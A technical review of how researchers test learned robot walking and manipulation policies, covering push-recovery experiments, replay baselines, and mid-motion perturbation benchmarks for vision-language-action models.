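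They also moved both kinds of controller from simulation to a real, cat-sized quadruped with springs in its joints. SAC's speed fell from 0.81 metres per second to 0.04, because it had learned rapid, jerky commands that the real motors could not follow well. The oscillators' speed fell only from 0.55 to 0.36, which was still the fastest walk recorded for that robot. The SAC policy had trained without the varied simulated conditions that engineers often use to prepare a policy for real hardware, so this shows little about how well a policy trained with them would transfer.

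### Comparing a policy with its own recording

When a robot recovers from a push under a learned policy, the tester needs to know whether it would have recovered without sensing the push. The most direct test is to record the policy's actions during an undisturbed run, then replay them from the same starting position and apply the same push at the same moment. Suppose the robot recovers from 90 of 100 pushes under the policy and from 70 under the replay. The body and the replayed actions were enough for those 70, so recovering from those pushes is not evidence that the policy was correcting anything.

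Experimenters should also replay the recording without a push. On a real robot no two starts are identical, and if the stride is unstable without feedback, small differences will grow until the robot falls. A simulator can reproduce the original run exactly, so that even an unstable stride replays perfectly, but a very small push is enough to reveal the instability.

The result also depends on which signals the tester records and replays. If the policy outputs desired joint angles, replaying them leaves the joint controllers running, so the comparison shows what the policy's sensing adds. Replaying the motor torques also removes the joint controllers' corrections. If a robot stays upright in the first replay but falls in the second, it needed feedback at the joints to stay upright.

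Training a policy with sensors does not push it to learn actions that also work without them, so a recording of its actions may be a poor example of open-loop control. To find out whether recovery *requires* sensing, the tester should optimise an open-loop controller for the same body and include pushes in the search. *Reflex-Informed Neuromuscular Reinforcement Learning for Muscle-Driven Locomotion* (2026) shows why the choice of baseline matters, although its baseline uses feedback. It compares fixed reflexes with a policy that adjusts the reflexes on the same simulated body. When a calf muscle lost 3 per cent of its strength, the fixed reflexes failed within 1.5 seconds, whereas the policy lasted the full 25 seconds even with a 17 per cent loss. But the fixed reflexes were a weak baseline for this test, because the optimiser had tuned them for full strength and they failed after a small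 change.

The strength of the push can change the ranking too. *NaviGait* (2025), which combines stored gaits with learned corrections, handled moderate pushes better than a policy trained to imitate a reference motion, but it handled extreme pushes worse. A tester should therefore compare the policy and the open-loop controller across the full range of push strengths.

The timing of a recovery can help explain what caused it. After a forward shove, the rimless wheel returns to its old speed but stays ahead of where it would have been, because nothing on a uniform slope returns it to its original schedule. A robot with a stable, clock-driven stride gets back in step with its clock, which the push doesn't affect. If a learned walker returns to its original schedule as well as its original stride, the tester should check whether the policy receives a clock signal before concluding that the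 policy measured the timing error and corrected it.

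## What do push tests show about learned walking policies?

Researchers often test learned walking policies by pushing the robot. They usually measure how hard a push the robot survives and compare the result with other policies, but they rarely compare the policy with a replay of its own actions. Many robots recover, so these tests are good evidence of persistence, but they are weaker evidence of what causes the recovery because the robot's body, its joint controllers and the pushes it experienced in training can all help.

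### How hard is a push?

In simulation, a tester can push a robot with a velocity kick or a timed force. A kick instantly changes the velocity of the robot's body by an amount Δv, while a timed force acts on the torso for a set period, often a tenth of a second. The impulse J puts both on one scale. For a timed force it is the force multiplied by the duration, and for a kick to a robot of mass m it is

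J = m·Δv

Dividing a push's impulse by the walker's mass gives the change in velocity the push would cause if the feet offered no resistance. Published tests differ greatly by this measure. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) kicked a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, in *ADP*, and *RecoverFormer* (2026) tests the same model with timed forces. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) pushed a simulated four-legged robot in *PACE*, and Park, Yu and colleagues (2020) pushed a simulated human figure in *Understanding the Stability of Deep Control Policies for Biped Locomotion*.

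| Study | Mass (kg) | Push | Impulse (N·s) | Impulse ÷ mass (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 33 | Velocity kick | 50–149 | 1.5–4.5 |
| Han and colleagues | 11.6 | 80 N for 0.48 s | 38 | 3.3 |
| *RecoverFormer* | 35 | 50–300 N for 0.1 s | 5–30 | 0.14–0.86 |
| Park and colleagues | 72 | About 200 N for 0.2 s | 40 | 0.56 |

Success rates in *RecoverFormer* were 100 per cent for forces up to 100 newtons and above 68 per cent at 250 to 300 newtons. These rates are not comparable with those of Lee and colleagues, because the gentlest kick they used on the same type of robot was nearly twice as strong as the hardest push in *RecoverFormer*.

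The tester also has to define success. *RecoverFormer* requires the robot to stay within 45 degrees of upright and return to stable standing within ten seconds. Park and colleagues required their figure to keep walking for ten seconds after the push. Besides the success rate, testers commonly report the recovery time and the largest impulse the robot withstands.

The timing of the push also matters. *Learning Control Policies for Fall prevention and safety in bipedal locomotion* (2022) simulates a person wearing a motorised hip device. The range of survivable pushes was largest when the push came 30 per cent of the way through the swing phase, the part of the stride when one leg is in the air, and smallest at 90 per cent. The two ranges differed by about 28 per cent. Park and colleagues also found that late pushes caused more falls, because the leg had little time to reach a better foothold.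 But late pushes also produced smaller sideways detours, so a tester who measured only the detour would have ranked them as easier.

### Four policies on one humanoid

Lee and colleagues trained four policies with the same network design, sensors, commands and schedule of training pushes, changing only the rewards. The first policy earned reward for following a commanded velocity and moving smoothly. The second added Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), an existing method in which another network learns to distinguish the policy's movements from reference movements, and the policy earns reward when that network fails. The third used the researchers' own method, Adversarial Dynamics Priors (ADP), which works the same way but compares momentum, foot forces and the timing of foot contacts instead of joint positions. The fourth earned reward for matching those quantities directly, without the extra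 network.

The main test was a kick of 3 metres per second, or 99 newton-seconds, from each of four directions. The researchers also varied the size of the kick to find the "80 per cent impulse", the largest impulse at which a policy still succeeded in at least 80 per cent of runs.

| Policy | Success at 99 N·s | 80 per cent impulse (N·s) | Mean recovery time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.5% | 49.5 | 10.52 |
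| Direct matching | 14.1% | 66.0 | 9.73 |
| AMP | 73.4% | 99.0 | 4.76 |
| ADP | 91.4% | 115.5 | 2.48 |

ADP clearly did best, but the table exaggerates some of its lead over AMP. The kicks increased in steps of 16.5 newton-seconds, so the two policies' 80 per cent impulses are only one step apart. AMP's value is also puzzling, because in the main test it succeeded in only 73.4 per cent of runs at exactly that impulse. (Perhaps the two figures come from separate sets of runs.)

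The recovery times include a fixed penalty for every fall. Since the plain policy fell in 94.5 per cent of runs and averaged 10.52 seconds, the penalty must have been about 11 seconds. Removing the penalties leaves an average of roughly 1.7 seconds for ADP's successful runs and 2.6 seconds for AMP's. So ADP recovered faster, but much of the difference in the table comes from AMP's extra falls.

ADP's success also depended heavily on how many time steps of movement the extra network evaluated at once. The success rate was 49.2 per cent with four-step windows and 33.6 per cent with sixteen-step windows, both well below AMP's. Lee and colleagues chose eight steps because it did best in these tests, which probably inflates the result a little.

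### Sticks and falling weights

Tests on real robots are usually smaller or less controlled. Lee and colleagues pushed a real G1 by hand and treated the results as a demonstration. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Booster Lab*, hit a humanoid with a 10-kilogram ball released from 1.3 metres up. They estimate that the ball transferred up to about 50 newton-seconds of momentum. That is roughly all the momentum it would have after such a fall, so the robot may have received less. They show the robot recovering but give no success rate.

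The most systematic hardware test comes from Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion*. Their robot, Bolt, has two legs, no arms and feet that touch the ground at a point. They pushed it more than 300 times with a stick that measured force, and added up the force over each push to get the impulse. In each direction, they pushed progressively harder until the robot fell.

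Bolt withstood stronger pushes from behind and from the sides than from the front or most of the corners. It seemed unusually resistant to pushes from one corner, which Roux and colleagues attributed to too few pushes there. This explanation is odd because fewer pushes would normally lower the largest impulse recorded. Stopping a test at the first fall can also miss stronger pushes that the robot would survive, as it would have with McGeer's passive walkers.

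Roux and colleagues illustrate Bolt's robustness with an impulse equal to 4 per cent of the robot's weight acting for one second, which would change its velocity by about 0.4 metres per second. In training, the robot had already received kicks of up to 0.5 metres per second along each horizontal axis.

### From ankles to hands

A robot that stays up after every push might be using the same response each time. Poddar, McCrory and colleagues (2026) report more varied responses in *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery*. They trained one policy for the Unitree H1-2 humanoid both to resist pushes and to get up after a fall. In 10,000 simulated trials from varied starting poses, including squatting, kneeling, sitting and lying on its back, the robot stood up 93.4 per cent of the time, taking five seconds on average. In most failures, the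 robot got stuck in a position from which it could not rise in time.

These trials are evidence of plasticity, since the robot reached the same posture from many starting points. The push tests provide evidence about its choice of means:

| Push while standing | Response |
|---|---|
| 50–100 N | Adjusts at the ankles |
| 100–200 N | Bends at the hips |
| 200–300 N | Takes a step |
| 300 N or more | Braces with its hands, then returns to upright |

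Much of this sequence follows from the mechanics of balance. The capture point is the place where a robot must step to bring itself to a stop. In a simple model, its position is

ξ = p + v·√(h/g)

where p is the horizontal position of the robot's centre of mass, v its horizontal velocity, h its height and g the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose h is 0.9 metres and the toes reach 12 centimetres in front of the centre of mass. A push that produces a velocity of 0.2 metres per second moves the capture point 6 centimetres forward, which is still within the feet, so the robot can stop without stepping. At 0.6 metres per second it moves 18 centimetres forward, and the robot has to step or find some other support. Any policy that survives both pushes will therefore show something like a change of strategy. *RecoverFormer* reports a similar shift from adjusting posture to taking several steps.

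The reward also encouraged this behaviour. Poddar and colleagues included terms for the position of the capture point relative to the feet, for keeping the centre of mass over the points of support, and for support from the hands and elbows at certain body heights. The policy therefore did not discover the use of hands from a reward only for standing. It did have to learn when to use each response, because they did not script the order of contacts or supply movements to copy. Training also included pushes of 50 to 300 newtons, followed by larger ones meant to knock the robot over.

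A policy trained without capture-point rewards, extra balance information or a gradual increase in difficulty never learned to get off the ground. The researchers removed all three at once, and they acknowledge that this one comparison cannot show which of them mattered.

*iGPC* (2026) describes a simulated humanoid that could grab a handrail when pushed, with no prescribed reaching movement, and compares it with a policy that used only its legs. After pushes that changed the robot's velocity by 2.5 to 3 metres per second, the version using ordinary sensors fell in 17 per cent of 512 trials, against 40 per cent for the legs-only policy, so reaching for the rail is useful. A tester could move the rail between trials to find out whether the robot aims for it or just throws out an arm. Similarly, blocking the place where the H1-2 usually steps would show whether it can find another foothold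 or use its hands sooner than usual.

### Which variable recovers?

Suppose a robot is walking north at 1 metre per second when a push moves it half a metre to the left and turns it ten degrees. A second later it is walking steadily at its original speed, but its heading and position have not recovered. If it walks another ten metres in the new direction, it will end up a further 1.7 metres from its original path.

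Han and colleagues would count this robot as recovered. They require its velocity error to stay below 0.12 metres per second, and its turning rate to stay within 0.12 radians per second of the command, for 0.12 seconds. Neither their criterion nor their reward depends on where the robot is or which way it faces. Returning to the commanded velocity and turning rate may be all a user wants from a robot steered with a joystick, but it is not evidence that the robot has a destination.

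Speed can also recover before balance does. Lee and colleagues found that after one sideways kick, the AMP policy returned to its commanded velocity while its body kept rocking by 10 to 15 degrees for almost two seconds. The ADP policy brought its tilt below 3 degrees within about 1.5 seconds, a difference that measuring velocity alone would have missed.

A policy's inputs can help to identify the variable it controls, but a policy may control a variable that it doesn't measure directly. Bolt's policy had no direct measurement of the robot's speed, and Roux and colleagues blame this for the robot's drift from the commanded speed, which occurred even without pushes. The policies that Lee and colleagues trained also lacked this measurement, yet some regained the commanded velocity quite accurately. A policy can partly infer the body's speed from the joint movements of a leg whose foot is on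 the ground.

Park and colleagues gave a tenth of the total reward weight to a term that encouraged the figure to walk along a straight line and return to it after a push. They also measured how far the figure strayed, and found detours comparable to those of human volunteers in an earlier experiment. According to their description, however, the policy received the positions of body parts relative to the body itself, but not its distance from the line. It is therefore unclear how the policy could have corrected a sideways displacement, unless it had inputs that the description omits.

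*METATRON* (2026) tests position more directly. To succeed, a simulated humanoid must reach a point on the floor and arrive upright, despite pushes to its torso every one to two seconds for the first five seconds. A robot that regained its speed but kept going in the wrong direction would fail. Under pushes of 600 to 800 newtons, each lasting a tenth of a second, every policy compared succeeded in fewer than 10 per cent of runs.

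### The joint controllers' share

The policies that Park, Lee, Poddar, Han, Roux, Chen and their colleagues trained all output desired joint angles, and controllers at the joints then move the joints toward those angles. On Bolt, the policy updates the desired angles 50 times a second and the joint controllers run 10,000 times a second, so for up to 20 milliseconds after a push, only the body and the joint controllers can respond.

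When a push moves a joint away from its desired angle, a PD controller's torque rises even if the policy's output doesn't change. A rise in torque is therefore ambiguous evidence of a learned strategy. Poddar and colleagues found that the ankle and hip torques rose when they pushed the real H1-2 by hand, and they took this as a sign that the strategies learned in simulation had carried over.

A rough calculation shows whether the ankle controllers could keep a standing robot upright by themselves. If the robot leans by a small angle θ, gravity tips it further with a torque of about mghθ. Ankles holding a fixed desired angle oppose this with a torque of Kθ, where K is their combined stiffness. The robot returns to upright only if K is greater than mgh. For a 35-kilogram robot whose centre of mass is 0.7 metres above its ankles, mgh is about 240 newton-metres per radian. If the ankles are less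 stiff than that and the robot still recovers, the policy must be changing the desired angles. (Even stiff ankles cannot save a robot that has begun to tip over the edge of its feet.)

Han and colleagues added another layer between the policy and the motors. Their system, PACE, estimates the unexpected torque at each joint and subtracts the estimate from the motor command. It also gives the estimate to the policy as an input. They compared it with a version that made only the torque correction, and with two existing methods. The robot was walking at 1 metre per second when a sideways force of 80 newtons pushed it for 0.48 seconds:

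| Method | Recovery time after the push ended |
|---|---|
| PACE | 72 ms |
| PACE, torque correction only | 144 ms |
| Standard baseline | 204 ms |
| HIMLoco | 300 ms |

The version with the torque correction recovered 60 milliseconds sooner than the baseline, and the version that gave the estimate to the policy recovered another 72 milliseconds sooner. These gaps may not come from those changes alone, because the researchers trained each version separately and the policies also differ. They also report only one recovery time per method, for one push at one moment. Timing within the stride affects recovery, so other pushes could change the gaps or even the ranking.

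The estimator is probably too slow to explain the result by itself. Its estimate x̂ of a disturbance x changes at the rate

x̂′ = L(x − x̂)

and Han and colleagues set L to 1. If the unit is one per second, as the equations imply, the estimate of a steady push reaches only 38 per cent of the true value after 0.48 seconds. It then takes about another second to fade, so during the 72-millisecond recovery the robot is still correcting for a push that has stopped. Han and colleagues themselves attribute the fast recovery to the policy and the compensation together.

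The estimator is better suited to lasting disturbances, which it counters much as the accumulator cancels a steady push on a carriage. With an extra 5 kilograms on the robot's back, PACE had a velocity error of 0.16 metres per second, compared with 0.19 for HIMLoco and 0.40 for the baseline. HIMLoco therefore handled the steady load much better than the baseline, although it recovered more slowly from the push.

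### The policy and its training

In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, one of the four policies succeeded in 5.5 per cent of runs and another in 91.4 per cent. All four controlled the same body, so the difference must come from what the networks learned. But a network can improve recovery without responding to the push, by producing a gait that is harder to upset. Park and colleagues found, for example, that their simulated figure survived more pushes when it walked with its knees bent by 30 degrees than when it walked normally.

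They also found better evidence of a response to the push itself. A policy trained without pushes survived only 3.0 per cent of test pushes in normal walking and 10.1 per cent when crouching. When it did survive, its next foot landed about as far forward as it would have without a push. A policy trained with pushes usually shortened that step, as human volunteers had done, and varied its foot placement with the force and timing of the push. Both policies had the same body and joint controllers, so the shorter step was probably learned.

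Lee and colleagues trained their plain policy with the same schedule of pushes as ADP, but it still fell in 94.5 per cent of test runs. Even so, training with pushes makes success harder to interpret, because a policy may have learned only a set of responses to the kind of push it practised, with no general ability to regain its balance. Park and colleagues, for example, matched the strength and timing of their training pushes to the human experiments that they also used to design their tests.

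### Runs that would separate the causes

Several comparison runs could separate these contributions. Researchers have tried some of them, at least approximately:

| Comparison run | What it would show | Closest published test |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the desired joint angles when the push begins | Whether the body and joint controllers can keep a standing robot up | None among these studies |
| Replay the desired joint angles from an undisturbed run | Whether a walking robot needs the policy to sense the push | Separately tuned oscillators, by Raffin and colleagues |
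| Switch off one layer of control | How much that layer adds | The hip device in *Learning Control Policies for Fall prevention and safety in bipedal locomotion* |
| Train the same policy without pushes | How much practice with pushes adds | The comparison by Park and colleagues |
| Use a kind of disturbance absent from training | Whether recovery extends beyond practised cases | Drops from a platform, by Han and colleagues |

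Freezing the joint angles is a useful comparison only for a standing robot, because a walking robot would stop in mid-stride and probably fall without any push. For walking, replaying the policy's actions is a fairer comparison. None of the push studies by Park, Lee, Poddar, Han, Roux or Chen and their colleagues reports either comparison. Raffin and colleagues come closest with their open-loop oscillators, but they tuned these separately, so their experiment does not show which of a learned policy's recoveries would still occur if its own actions were replayed.

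Some systems make it easy to switch off one layer. Turning on the learned recovery policy in the simulated hip device enlarged the range of survivable pushes by 35 per cent. In *LocoWM*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a robot with wheeled legs, froze it, and trained a second network to add corrections to its actions. Because the original policy stays the same, running the robot with and without the corrections shows what they add. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of the original policy, the body and the joint controllers, and the original policy had already trained with pushes.

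Tests with unfamiliar disturbances are more common, although researchers do not always describe them as such. Poddar and colleagues moved their policy to a second simulator with stricter contact physics and pushed the robot with up to 500 newtons. Without a push, the robot stood up from every starting pose they tried. With a 200-newton push, it recovered more than half the time from standing or squatting. From sitting or lying down, it succeeded less than 25 per cent of the time once the force exceeded 100 newtons.

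Han and colleagues trained their policies only on flat ground, then made the real robot walk off platforms of different heights. With PACE, it succeeded in all five attempts at 16 centimetres. The version with only the torque correction failed all five at that height, and the baseline failed every attempt at 10 centimetres and above. The robot also carried 11.5 kilograms, nearly its own weight, after training with at most 3 kilograms of added mass. It is less clear whether the sideways push was new to these policies. The researchers don't list pushes among the conditions they varied in training, but the information available during training included external forces.

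Roux and colleagues pulled a carpet from under the robot Bolt while it was walking, and the robot kept its balance. The training conditions they list include different levels of friction but no moving floor, so this kind of disturbance was probably new to the policy. However, they describe only one such recovery. A more systematic test would exclude certain push directions, durations and points of contact from training, and report the success rate for those pushes separately.

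## What do learned manipulation policies do when an object or the arm is displaced?

When a tester moves the object a robot arm is about to pick up, some learned policies follow the object and others reach for where it used to be. The response probably depends on how much object positions varied in training. Most of the evidence comes from simulated tabletops, where a tester can repeat a run exactly up to the moment of a change. It mainly concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are policies that follow written instructions.

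Push tests on walking robots disturb only the body, but a manipulation test can displace the arm and the object separately. This is useful because different kinds of policy should fail in different ways:

| What the policy does | Target moved before the start | Target moved in mid-reach | Arm displaced in mid-reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replays stored positions | Reaches for the old place | Reaches for the old place | Recovers |
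| Replays stored movements | Reaches for the old place | Reaches for the old place | Misses by the displacement |
| Looks once, then reaches blind | Follows the target | Reaches for the old place | Recovers only if it commands positions |
| Keeps looking | Follows the target | Follows the target | Recovers |

The first two rows differ because a policy can output either positions ("go to this point above the table") or movements ("go two centimetres left"). If the arm is displaced by 5 centimetres, replaying a stored list of positions brings it back to its path, while replaying a stored list of movements makes it miss by 5 centimetres.

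Many VLAs fall between the last two rows. They predict a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and execute several of them from a queue before observing the scene again. Until that next observation, the arm is open-loop with respect to the object, and the policy cannot correct its course.

### Moving the target before the first action

VLAs often succeed in more than 90 per cent of runs on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks such as putting a grocery item in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, argue that these scores reveal little, because the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted by barely visible amounts. They made larger changes to a task in which the robot has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket:

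- When they put a can of alphabet soup in place of the bottle, the robot grasped the soup.
- When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on the air where it normally stood.
- When they moved the bottle, the gripper went to the old place.
- When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot made almost the same movement as before and picked up the dressing.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policies had memorised their movements. They describe the motions as nearly unchanged, but they base this on example runs rather than a measured comparison of paths, and some examples are stronger evidence than others. A policy that looked for whatever stood in the usual spot would also have grasped the soup. The run with random letters is weak evidence about whether the policy was tracking the bottle, because the scene alone may have been enough to identify the task. The run with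 the moved bottle is the best evidence that the policy was replaying memorised movements, since the robot could see the bottle and still went elsewhere.

They also moved targets by increasing distances. The policies OpenVLA and π0 always failed beyond a shift of about 0.2 units. A newer policy, π0.5, sometimes succeeded at shifts of up to about 0.4 units.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten policies on the same tasks. Adding unrelated objects to the table made little difference to five of them, but moving the target lowered success substantially. For most policies, changing the arm's starting pose lowered it even more. The layout column below combines added objects with moved targets, so it understates the effect of moving the target.

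| Policy | Undisturbed (%) | Layout changed (%) | Arm's starting pose changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 31.6 | 4.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 77.1 | 37.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 70.4 | 6.6 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 70.3 | 24.8 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 34.3 | 50.3 |

For nine of the ten policies, all except UniVLA, the success rate fell more when the arm's pose was changed than when the layout was. A policy that replays stored movements could produce this result, but so could one that looks at the scene and responds badly to an arm pose it has never seen, and success rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

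Fei and colleagues also blacked out the cameras. With every image black, the policies almost never succeeded, which rules out a replay that needs no images, but not a policy that recognises the scene from the first image and then replays the matching motion. A more informative test blacked out only the fixed camera. Three policies that still had a wrist camera succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of runs. The wrist camera moves with the gripper, so its image changes as the gripper approaches the target, which is the kind of signal a feedback controller needs.

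### How far a stored position can get

Allada, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, examined whether LIBERO's tasks require a robot to locate the target. In one group of ten tasks, the task files allow the target to start anywhere in a square 5 centimetres wide. But in the starting states that come with the benchmark, the target's positions span at most 1.9 centimetres, and in six of the ten tasks it always starts at the same point.

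Researchers built a controller that uses no visual input. It takes the task number, looks up the average positions of the target and basket, and performs a programmed pick-and-place motion between them. On one task, it succeeded in 25 of 30 runs. When they varied the target's position across the declared square, it succeeded in 10 of 30. The same motion program succeeded in all 30 runs when they gave it the target's true position, so the new positions were not harder to reach.

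Ten successes may seem a lot for a controller that doesn't know where the target is, but a stored position only has to be close enough. In a separate test, Allada and colleagues deliberately shifted the point at which the controller tried to grasp:

| Error in the grasping point | Successes on one task | Successes on another |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 1 cm | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
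| 2 cm | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 4 cm | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 8 cm | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The stored position in the main experiment was the centre of the square. About a third of the square lies within 1.6 centimetres of that point, so success in a third of runs is roughly what one would expect if the gripper tolerated errors of up to 1.6 centimetres.

The audit shows that a policy could score well on these tasks by using a stored position, though not that any trained policy does so. Training on similar positions therefore does little to make a policy learn to locate the target.

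The audit also suggests that replay alone may not explain all the results in LIBERO-PRO. Zhou and colleagues do not define their unit of distance. If it is the metre, OpenVLA and π0 sometimes succeeded with targets displaced by far more than the 4 centimetres at which using a stored position failed, so the models must have been locating the target to some extent. If the unit is much smaller, a stored position could explain all of the models' successes.

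### Changing the scene in mid-motion

A change made before the first action cannot show whether a policy corrects a movement already under way. Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, tested this with CALVIN, an existing set of simulated tasks in which a robot carries out five instructions in a row. Each test case compares three runs:

1. In the Base run, the policy carries out the instructions undisturbed while the software records every action.
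2. In the Mid run, the simulator starts again and replays the recorded actions until the robot is part of the way through one instruction. For a moved target, this is usually when the gripper first comes within 6 centimetres of it. The tester then makes the change and hands control back to the policy, with its memory and any queued actions intact.
3. In the Pre run, the simulator replays the actions only up to the start of that instruction. The tester makes the same change there, and the policy begins the instruction in the changed scene.

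The replay makes everything before the change identical, so an earlier chance event can't explain a difference between runs. As a check, Pakdamansavoji replayed runs without changing anything. Of 293 such runs, 283 matched the original exactly and 290 gave the same outcome for every instruction.

The three success rates split the loss into two parts:

Mid − Base = (Pre − Base) + (Mid − Pre)

The difference between Base and Pre runs measures the loss from working in the changed scene, and the difference between Pre and Mid runs measures the effect of meeting the change in mid-motion. For example, a policy called GR-1 completed the affected instruction in 66.5 per cent of Base runs, 53.4 per cent of Pre runs and 56.6 per cent of Mid runs. It lost 13.1 points from the changed scene but regained 3.2 when the change came in mid-motion, for a total loss of 9.9 points.

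Pakdamansavoji tested ten policies under eight kinds of change. Five, such as image noise and different lighting, mainly affected what the robot saw. The other three moved the target, moved its destination, or added an obstacle. Averaged over all eight, the policies lost between 4.4 and 9.9 points.

These averages understate the effect of a change, because they include cases in which it never happened. Sometimes the robot had already failed an earlier instruction, or the simulator could find no suitable place for the target. Such cases keep their Base result and count as no loss. The smaller target move, 6 centimetres for a block, lowered the average by 13.4 points, and the larger one, 12 centimetres with a rotation, lowered it by only 10.6, because the smaller move took place in 66 per cent of its cases and the larger in 36 per cent. Dividing each loss by the share of cases in which the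 move took place gives about 20 points for the smaller move and 29 for the larger.

### Did the gripper follow the block?

The policies completed the instruction in 463 of the 613 runs in which the perturbation moved a target block. Replaying the Base recording would have taken the gripper to the block's old position, at least 6 centimetres from the new one, so most of these successes are good evidence that the policy followed the block. Replaying the rest of that recording after moving the block would show how many successes need no correction.

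The failures don't look like replays either. The gripper came within 3 centimetres of the block's old position in only 27 of the 150 failed runs. It also did so in 61 successful runs, so passing the old position hardly predicted failure. In 34 of the failed runs, the robot completed a different task from the benchmark.

Pakdamansavoji also measured how soon the gripper began moving more toward the new position than the old one for at least five consecutive steps. This happened in every run, after a median delay of 0 to 16 steps, depending on the policy. It does not always show that the policy reacted, because a block can land further along the path the gripper was already taking. A delay of zero steps is probably due to this more often than to an instant reaction.

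The average loss from a moved target was about 12 points whether the block moved before the reach (the Pre runs) or during it. This helps to rule out a policy that checks the block's position only once, just before reaching, because such a policy would follow a block that moved before the reach but miss one that moved during it.

### Displacing the arm and loosening its grip

Pakdamansavoji also displaced the gripper by 5 or 10 centimetres in a random horizontal direction. The policies lost 4.2 points on average, or 5.6 points counting only the cases in which the gripper was displaced. Whether the displacement came before or during the movement made no detectable difference.

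How much a recovery shows about goal-directedness depends on whether the policy outputs movements or positions. The simulator moved the arm's reference point along with the arm, so the low-level controller did not pull the gripper back. A replay of stored movements would therefore have missed by 5 or 10 centimetres, and a policy that outputs movements must usually have corrected the error itself. A policy that outputs positions can recover with almost no correction of its own, because its next command sends the arm to the right place from wherever it is.

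In another test, the gripper let go of a block it was carrying. Where this happened, success fell by 4.9 points on average, so the robots usually finished the instruction anyway, presumably by picking the block up again. A robot replaying recorded movements would have carried on with an empty gripper. The 4.9-point estimate comes from only 11 to 26 cases per policy.

### When a queue helps

Following the new scene isn't always the best response. Changes to what the robot saw reduced performance by 5.4 points less when they came mid-motion than when they were present from the start. To find out why, Pakdamansavoji added two kinds of run. One discarded the policy's queued actions when the change occurred, and the other also returned the arm and the policy's memory to their state at the start of the instruction.

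Returning them to the start lowered success for every policy, by 3.0 to 20.4 points compared with the Mid run. A robot that is already close to the block has less left to do with a noisy image. (The comparison exaggerates this somewhat, because the returned robot had only the remaining time in which to begin again.)

The policy X-VLA predicts 30 actions and carries out 20 before processing a new image. Most of its benefit came from this queue of planned actions. Its Mid run beat the run that began again by 6.2 points, and discarding the queue removed 4.7 of those points. X-VLA therefore did better under image noise partly because it was still carrying out actions it had planned from a clear image. A tester who scored only success would mistake this for recovery.

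A queue of planned actions should hurt performance when the block moves, because the actions lead to the block's old position. The evidence for this is thin. Discarding the queue in another policy, FLOWER, recovered about a quarter of the performance it had lost to changes in the objects or the robot, but the margin of error was wide.

### Why do the results differ so much?

Robots in LIBERO-PRO reached for the object's original position, while most of those in CALVIN-MAX followed the block. Timing can't be the main reason for this difference, because in CALVIN-MAX, moving the block before the reach reduced performance about as much as moving it mid-reach. The objects may have been moved different distances, and LIBERO-PRO's unit of distance is unclear. One paper also describes the robots' motion from a few examples, while the other uses measurements of every run.

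The most likely reason is how the policies were trained. In CALVIN, each instruction begins wherever the last one left the robot and the objects, and the policies were trained on three scenes before Pakdamansavoji tested them in a fourth, so memorized positions are of little use. On some LIBERO tasks, relying on memorized positions works almost as well as locating objects visually.

Results for X-VLA support this explanation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Recovery*, disturbed several policies partway through long LIBERO tasks and recorded how often each still finished:

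| Policy | Arm collision (%) | Failed grasp (%) | Object displaced (%) | Object tipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 60.5 | 51.2 | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| π0.5 | 37.0 | 65.0 | 43.8 | 28.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 18.7 | 65.0 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 15.7 | 46.0 | 16.3 | 15.5 |

On LIBERO tasks, X-VLA usually recovered when the arm was disturbed but almost never when the object moved, as a policy replaying stored positions would. Yet a version of X-VLA trained for CALVIN completed the instruction in 77.6 per cent of the CALVIN-MAX runs in which the target block moved. The two versions share a design but were trained on different data, which could explain the gap. The LIBERO tasks were also longer, and the displacements may have been larger, so training need not account for all of it. Researchers could test the effect of training directly by training one design twice, once with objects in fixed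 positions and once with objects in varied positions.

The policies' use of language follows the same pattern. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of LIBERO tasks without an instruction as with one. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robots still tended to go for the original object. In CALVIN, where the same scene is used with many instructions, Pakdamansavoji replaced the instruction with a new one. The policies completed the new task in 77 to 100 per cent of cases when they had the new instruction from the start. When it arrived mid-motion, they completed the task 9.4 percentage points less often on average, but only 4 of the 38 failed runs ended with the old task done instead.

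*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the model for CALVIN-MAX, introduced changes in mid-motion on LIBERO's own tasks. It compared an undisturbed run with a disturbed one for 8,000 cases, without a Pre run in each case. Success fell for all fourteen policies, by 11.0 to 25.7 points. For eleven of them, moving the target was the most harmful of eight changes. Together, moving the target and moving its destination lowered success by 21.2 to 52.4 points.

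These losses are larger than those in CALVIN-MAX, partly because the change occurred in nearly every case. SmolVLA had the smallest overall loss, but this is misleading because it succeeded in only 26.1 per cent of undisturbed runs. The change turned 56.1 per cent of those successes into failures.

### Starting from a robot's own mistakes

A tester can also let the robot create the disturbance. For *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected runs that had gone wrong, for example because the robot had knocked an object aside or lost its grip. They replayed each run up to the point where it had gone off course, then gave the policy under test control of the robot and the original instruction.

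On LIBERO tasks, UnifoLM succeeded more often than π0.5 in ordinary runs (98.83 per cent compared with 94.17 per cent), but it recovered less often when an object or the arm was displaced (48.00 per cent compared with 64.40 per cent).
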